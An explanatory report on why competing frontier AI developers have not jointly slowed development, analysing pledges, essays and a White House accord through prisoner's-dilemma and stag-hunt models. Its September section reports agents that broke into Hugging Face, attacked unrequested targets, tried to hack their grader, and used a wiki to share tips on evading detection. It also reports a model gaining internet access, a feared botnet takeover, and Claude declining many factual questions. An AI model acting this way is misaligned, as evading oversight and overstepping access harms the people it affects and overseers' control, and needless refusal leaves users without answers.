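# Why competing AI developers do not coordinate, and what that shows about their beliefs

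## What would it mean for AI developers to coordinate?

A few companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several of their leaders say the technology could cause a catastrophe. The dangers they name include AI systems escaping human control and people using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In September 2026 the leaders of four of these companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), but the companies have continued to compete.

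Coordination means any arrangement in which what one developer does depends on what its rivals agree to do. It ranges from two companies sharing information about a security flaw to a legal limit on how fast anyone may build a stronger model. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. Pacing means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. A pause is the extreme form of pacing, and some people who favour pacing do not want one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing in his sense does not mean halting the training of models.

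### The companies and what they compete for

The research organisation Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), defines frontier developers as those at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It estimates that five American developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs (part of the company that owns Facebook) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, headed by Elon Musk). Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese companies as frontier developers, because they compete globally on capability with less hardware. Its *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* names six notable ones: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

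Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, identifies a smaller group of leading developers. He sees the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them. A deal among the three leaders would need only those three companies to agree. A deal that also covered China would need many more, and the Chinese companies compete as fiercely with one another as with the American ones.

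AI companies compete most visibly for customers. Early in 2026 OpenAI sold mainly to consumers and Anthropic mainly to businesses, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). The companies also compete for investors. In September Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI sought at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Much of the money goes on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, about triple its budget for the year before. The companies also compete for researchers, whose pay keeps rising, and they compete on speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*,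 the economist Li Gan (2026) models the rivalry as a contest for commercial leadership in which the sooner a company develops AI better than any human expert, the better its odds of winning.

Rivalry does not stop these companies from making agreements with one another. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies, including Google. But a lease has a price, and a court will enforce it. An agreement to develop AI more slowly would require each company to hold back in the area where they compete and to rely on the others' promises about work done in private.

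### From shared findings to a binding limit

Sharing safety findings is the least demanding form of coordination for a company. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), testified in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to attack them, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards.

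Sharing information about dangerous capabilities and failures does not require any company to slow development, but it takes staff time and carries some risk. A company that reports a dangerous new capability also tells its competitors what its models can do, and a regulator or plaintiff may obtain a frank account of a failure. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing.

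Companies take on more risk when they test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint exercise of this kind in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that it focused on publicly released models and suggests that the two companies may have feared regulators' attention if they went further. There is also a commercial reason to hold back unreleased models, since a rival with access to one learns what is coming and perhaps when.

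Developers can coordinate by adopting common standards for how each company works. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and audits. Meeting such standards costs money and can delay a release, and it costs the most for the company furthest from meeting them. The accord has no penalties, and Gan points out that it does not limit how fast the signatories develop AI.

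Some good practices spread without any agreement between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top. Competition of this kind promotes safety only through practices that help a company win recruits, customers or good press, which slowing down may not do.

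A pause conditional on others would directly slow development. Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing models of that type until they have dealt with the danger. A company can also make a conditional offer without such a scheme, by stating publicly that it will slow down if named others verifiably do the same. The company gives up little until somebody accepts the offer. It then loses time and must submit to checks that it has slowed down, including on models it has not released. If the others cheat, it also falls behind them.

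Gan's model gives a sense of how much ground a company would lose by slowing down. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, with half the company's compute going to capability research, and 22.1 months with a quarter. The delay is fairly short because the company's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, but four months is still a lot of ground to lose. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download), made by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026.

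The most restrictive form of coordination is a joint limit that binds every developer by contract, statute or treaty. Amodei has proposed putting speed limits into law. In Gan's model, a common rule that sets one research share for all companies to maximise their joint payoff lengthens the 18 months to 69. Each company would wait more than four extra years for the largest rewards and would lose the freedom to change its mind, but it would keep its competitive position because all the companies would arrive together. A strict limit on all developers can therefore weaken a company's position less than a mild slowdown it undertakes alone, provided the limit covers all the serious competitors.

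In this model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. The common rule, which does limit speed, lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration. They also depend on the assumption that months of safety research make later models much safer. If that assumption is roughly right, standards alone reduce the risk much less than a limit on speed does.

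### A small game

Whether a company will make such sacrifices depends partly on what it expects the others to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. A game has players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that rank the results by how much a player likes them, counting everything the player cares about, which may include money and other people's safety. In the game below, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

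| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A player's best response is the action that gets it the most, given what the other player does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is A's best response either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 2 each. That outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. But both would have preferred to cooperate and get 3 each.

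This game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 2 instead of 4, the game would be a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Joint cooperation and joint defection are then both equilibria, and the problem is whether the players trust each other. If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating yields A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), while defecting yields 2 either way. Cooperating is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. When cooperating means pausing, this figure is the trust threshold, the probability that the rival will pause above which a developer does better to pause too.

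Cutting the payoff for joint cooperation from 3 to 1.5 in the table as printed turns the game into deadlock. Both players now prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so there is no cooperation problem to solve. An onlooker who could see the players' choices but not their payoffs would see both defect, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Three explanations for the same conduct

Journalists and employees of the companies often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That description fits only if the developers want a joint slowdown, and they may not. There are three broad explanations for why a developer has not joined one, and each calls for a different remedy.

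One explanation is that the developer does not want a joint slowdown, whatever it says in public. It may expect to win, think the danger is small, or value the benefits of AI too much to wait for them. Neither better verification nor a change in the law would persuade such a company to slow down. In September David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. But failing to slow down alone would not prove that, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player that sincerely wants joint cooperation still defects when it has to act alone.

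Another possibility is that the developer wants a joint slowdown but cannot rely on its rivals to slow down too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, takes this view, saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The employees' testimony is some evidence, since they see the pressure from inside, but they do not decide which agreements a company would sign.

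Or the developer may want a joint slowdown and trust its rivals enough, but be unable to agree to one lawfully. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and an agreement to hold back development could look like one to restrict output. Amodei has called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that, within days of the September statements, the companies faced a suit alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

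The explanations can be hard to separate even in theory. Suppose the players in the stag hunt above expect a legal penalty worth 1.5 if they both cooperate. Joint cooperation now gives each player 1.5, while joint defection still gives 2, so the law creates a deadlock between two players who would gladly have cooperated. Different explanations can also fit the same company, depending on the form of coordination. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for limits on its speed. Distrust or law is not needed to explain why his company has not joined a general halt, but might be needed to explain why it has not joined a joint speed limit.

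### Beliefs and preferences

Even if an observer could rule out the law as the reason, a developer's decision not to slow down would not be enough to show that it doubts that AI is dangerous. A choice under uncertainty depends on both beliefs, such as how likely disaster is, and preferences, such as how bad it would be to lose.

A developer deciding whether to slow down alone has beliefs about how much doing so would lower the probability of disaster (*d*) and how much it would raise the probability of losing the race (*l*). It also has preferences, which determine how bad it considers disaster (*D*) and losing (*L*). Slowing down is the better choice when *d* × *D* is greater than *l* × *L*.

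In a hypothetical case, a calm developer and a worried one both rate the harm of a disaster at 100, and both expect that slowing down would raise their chance of losing by 50 percentage points. The calm developer thinks slowing down would lower the probability of disaster by 2 points, and it rates the harm of losing at 10. Slowing down would cut its expected harm from disaster by 2 but add 5 from losing, so it races. The worried developer thinks slowing down would lower the probability of disaster by 10 points, but it dreads a rival's victory and rates the harm of losing at 40. Slowing down would cut its expected harm from disaster by 10 but add 20 from losing, so it races too. It would slow down if it rated losing at 10, as the calm developer does.

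The division is less clean in practice than in the formula. How bad a developer thinks it would be to lose depends on its beliefs about who would win and what they would do. For example, a developer may dread losing because it expects its rival to be careless and fears that this would lead to disaster.

The formula also leaves out the overall probability of disaster and includes only how much the developer's own restraint would change it. A company's leaders could put the chance of disaster at one in two and still see no reason to slow down alone, if they expected their rivals to carry on and create the same risk without them.

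## What have the developers offered, agreed and refused?

OpenAI made the earliest promise of this kind in its April 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise is triggered by a rival's progress, regardless of how safe or dangerous AI looks at the time. OpenAI named no outside judge of which rivals were careful enough to qualify, so it would have to conclude for itself that it was losing and that the rival deserved its help.

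Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but delayed its public release. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company used the model for safety research first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No company paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same year. Amodei now writes that a slowdown made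 little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra months. The models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made pledges about dangerous models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The pledges shared the same wording, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no company's promise depended on another's.

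### Joint tests, Davos and a weakened pledge

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already on the market. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

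The tests revealed faults in both companies' models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Neither company tied its development schedule to the other's findings. The exercise is good evidence that fierce competitors can inspect each other's released models, but a pacing agreement would require someone to inspect models before they are released.

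Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 and discussed slowing down. Hassabis said a somewhat slower pace might be good, to give society time to get things right, but that it would take coordination. In a separate interview, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer more time but did not think he could take it, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work it out.

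Hassabis and Amodei set different conditions for slowing down. Hassabis wanted everybody to stop together. Amodei wanted to cut off China's supply of chips, after which an understanding among a few American companies might be enough. Neither proposed a date, a test for when to slow down or a document to sign.

The following month Anthropic weakened a promise it had made alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the policy required for those models, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic now promised to delay development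 if its leaders believed both that the company led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's old policy required it to stop on grounds of danger alone. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is also in the lead, so it doesn't have to delay if it is level with its rivals or behind them, however great it thinks the danger is. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to slow down at any moment, and perhaps none would in a close race.

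### The June proposal and the July statement

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, the company's arm for research on AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can design and build its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reports that Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point but did think it was already speeding up its own development at an alarming pace. The essay ended by calling for a slowdown and raising the possibility of a verified pause coordinated among developers.

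The June terms were the closest Anthropic had come to a conditional offer. Its February policy had made a delay depend on its own position in the race, while the June terms made it depend on what rivals did and on some way of checking that they had done it. A company level with its competitors could accept the June terms without falling behind, as long as the checks worked.

On 28 July employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories write that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They believe the world has no technical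 or governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

They ask the US government only to support an international effort to develop those tools, and they do not ask anybody to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They also promise nothing on behalf of their employers, so a company could support the whole statement and keep working at full speed.

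*Pacing the Frontier* carried weight largely because of who signed it. A copy of the signatory list from the first day has 1,134 entries, including 267 for people who chose to remain anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the statement and went further, asking for clear, mandatory rules.

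Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) noted, and so did staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories. The public list of signatories also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Kaplan, who five months earlier had explained why Anthropic would no longer promise to stop alone. Kaplan's signature is compatible with that explanation, since the statement also describes the pressure on each company not to slow down by itself.

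John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that the industry might need ways to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. This can matter when companies privately favour a slowdown without knowing that their rivals do too, and each would slow down only if it expected the others to. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

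OpenAI gave the strongest endorsement of any company. Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported. He also said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials as models became more capable, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

### 12 September 2026

By September, several events had made the companies' safety record a political issue. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of open-source AI models. Researchers later discovered an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection.

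In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Both remarks appear in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

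In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he took as a warning to the whole industry. The damage was small, but the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

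His plan had three parts, and he attached different conditions to each.

Under the proposal for embedded evaluators, every frontier company would give outside experts permanent access much like an employee's. The experts would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the safety of its models, including how it trains them. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as a possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this part immediately, without waiting for others. According to Nolan, its evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to make the same commitment.

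Amodei described what he called democratic coordination, in which the frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Anthropic did not commit to any such limit on its own. Amodei wrote that the legally difficult kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

Governments would handle global coordination. The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with measures that every country has reason to want, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei said they should do this only as far as possible, and with serious attention to verifying compliance. He did not think the three parts had to happen in strict order.

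He also proposed that, until China joined them, companies in the democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese companies. "If we slow down by more than this amount", he wrote in a passage Berkowitz quotes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. The offer therefore shrinks as Chinese developers catch up, even if every American company keeps its word.

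The essay's most concrete promise was that Anthropic would let outside evaluators see how it works, including its work on models still in training. Anthropic did not say how much it would slow down. The access matters for coordination because rivals cannot tell from Anthropic's released products whether it has slowed down. Amodei described the evaluators as the key to making any commitment on pacing verifiable.

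The replies came within nine hours. Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz reports that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter. Musk did not commit SpaceXAI to anything in his reply.

Altman answered at half past twelve. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale is a sacrifice of a kind, but it does not limit development, and OpenAI could still raise money privately.

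Hassabis replied that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

All four men endorsed a slower pace, but the only specific promise came from two companies, which said they would admit evaluators. None of the four gave a figure for how fast a company could go or a date when it would slow down. Berkowitz therefore overstated the replies when he summed up the day as one on which the industry's leaders had vowed to limit themselves, though he also wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

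Amodei had asked for the government's support, but President Trump rejected pacing during a visit to Ireland, saying it would give China a competitive advantage. On 14 September, Grech reports, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### Two pauses and an accord

OpenAI did pause some of its work in these months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this pause and what followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and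 a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These were unilateral acts. The September pause began with a fault inside OpenAI and ended when the company was ready to resume, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. OpenAI also kept competing for customers during the pause. On 29 September, it launched a range of products at its annual developer conference, including a personal assistant that can act more independently, according to Basu.

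On the same day the companies' leaders were at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it that day.) The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they agreed companies should have:

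- Each company should monitor what its models can do, and how well they are aligned with its intentions, during training and after release. It should watch for biological, chemical and cyber risks and make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment of the controls.
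- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and see that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The commitment is mutual and covers more of the industry than the exchange of 12 September, because Meta and Nvidia joined. But it requires less than Amodei's plan. An outside auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with permanent access like an employee's.

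The companies accepted no legal obligation, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. It includes only a statement that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was "a start", and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, in Basu's account.

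### From a proposal to a draft law

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators, so it had started to carry out the one measure it had promised unconditionally. The rest of the plan had moved from the companies to the legislature. Amodei outlined a possible US law with five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
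- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- The law would pace the frontier as a whole.

He wrote that Anthropic had already taken some first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He also claimed that the company had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees only in part in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of its circumstances.

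Amodei also attached conditions to the law. He wanted it to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for the harm they cause, and did not want compliance with the new rules to protect a company from being sued. These conditions make the proposal harder to read as a request for legal protection, though they do not address antitrust.

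He still opposed a stop or pause in AI development, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not slow AI development in either country.

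Mowshowitz, writing on 2 December, supported the principles on state law and liability but questioned Amodei's "race to the top". He argued that Anthropic's strategy leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also cited Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

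### Is there a binding mutual limit?

None of these steps obliges two or more developers to slow down. The companies have made mutual commitments to share information about flaws, test each other's released models and adopt internal controls, but these don't restrict how fast they may improve their models. The proposals that would restrict speed depend on rivals, governments or both. In November, Amodei was still asking for a statutory speed limit, which he would have had less reason to do if his company and its main competitors had already bound themselves to a limit.

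The public statements of 12 September contain no terms that one company could enforce against another. The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit allege that the companies did agree to slow down, and a secret agreement would not appear in this record. The table below sorts the steps taken by the developers and their employees, and shows which would affect the speed of development.

| Date | Step | Kind | Effect on speed |
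|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter clause | Unilateral act | OpenAI stops competing if a safer project nears AGI first |
| 2022 | Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Unilateral act | Delayed one product |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies' pledges in Seoul | Unilateral acts in parallel | Each company stops at a threshold it sets itself |
| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum members' agreement to share information | Mutual commitment | None |
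| Summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's released models | Mutual commitment, for one exercise | None |
| January 2026 | Hassabis's support for a pause | Conditional offer | A pause, if every company and country joins |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's revised scaling policy | Unilateral act | A delay, if Anthropic leads and sees significant risk |
| June 2026 | Anthropic Institute's proposal | Conditional offer | A pause, if coordinated and verified |
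| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Request to government | None until the tools exist and somebody uses them |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI's pauses | Unilateral acts | Stopped some training for about two weeks, then the most capable models for 11 days |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators | Unilateral acts, OpenAI's in answer to Anthropic's | None directly, but makes a slowdown easier to verify |
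| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's plan for common limits among democracies | Conditional offer and request to government | A slowdown no longer than the lead over China |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Mutual commitment, voluntary | None |
| November 2026 | Amodei's outline of a law | Request to government | A speed limit on every company the law covers |

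## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma usually argue, as Axios did in July, that everybody may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a similar choice, in which companies either slow down and risk falling behind or press ahead and risk losing control.

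Many researchers start by treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races to build capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The assumption is older than the AI race. In a review of Andrew Kydd's 2005 book on trust between states, the political scientist Slantchev observed that analysts of international cooperation usually assume a prisoner's dilemma.

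What would help depends on which game the companies are playing. In a stag hunt, a company would pause if it were confident enough that its rivals would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would not be enough, and something would have to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for continuing.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, works the claim out mathematically. In its model, two countries each choose either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, less than one half. If either or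 both accelerate, both countries lose *c*, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the cost of accelerating is *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and a stag hunt when *c* is 3.

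The paper's title therefore names only one of its two results. The size of *c*, which the paper does not estimate, determines which result applies. The model also assumes that governments set the pace and companies follow. This assumption fits the United States in 2026 poorly, because the president rejected pacing and the companies chose their own speed.

### When racing alone stops paying

A philosophy teacher disputed the label more directly in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted in August 2026 on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality. The post responds to two writers who think the race cannot be stopped. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" because the temptation to break out of it and reach superintelligence first would be too great. Hunter Ash argued this year that the winner takes all and that "there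 is no pause button".

The essay's model works for two countries or two companies, and one set of numbers is enough to illustrate it. A developer gets 1 for winning the race safely, −1 for losing to a rival whose AI is safe, and 0 if both pause. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, both developers get −9, and *p* now stands for the chance of that happening. Each developer has a 50% chance of winning if both race, and a developer that races alone is sure to win.

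A developer that races alone gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −9 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 10*p*. A developer that pauses while its rival races gets −1 or −9 with the same probabilities, an average of −1 − 8*p*. If both race, each is equally likely to end up in either position, so its average payoff is halfway between those two averages, at −9*p*.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Developer's payoff | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
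|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Pause | 1 − 10*p* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Pause | Race | −1 − 8*p* | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Race | Race | −9*p* | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At 5 percent, a developer does better to race whether its rival pauses (0.5 versus 0) or races (−0.45 versus −1.4). Both developers would still rather pause together than race together, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a developer does better to pause if its rival pauses, because racing alone is worth −1. It still does better to race if its rival races, so the game is now a stag hunt.

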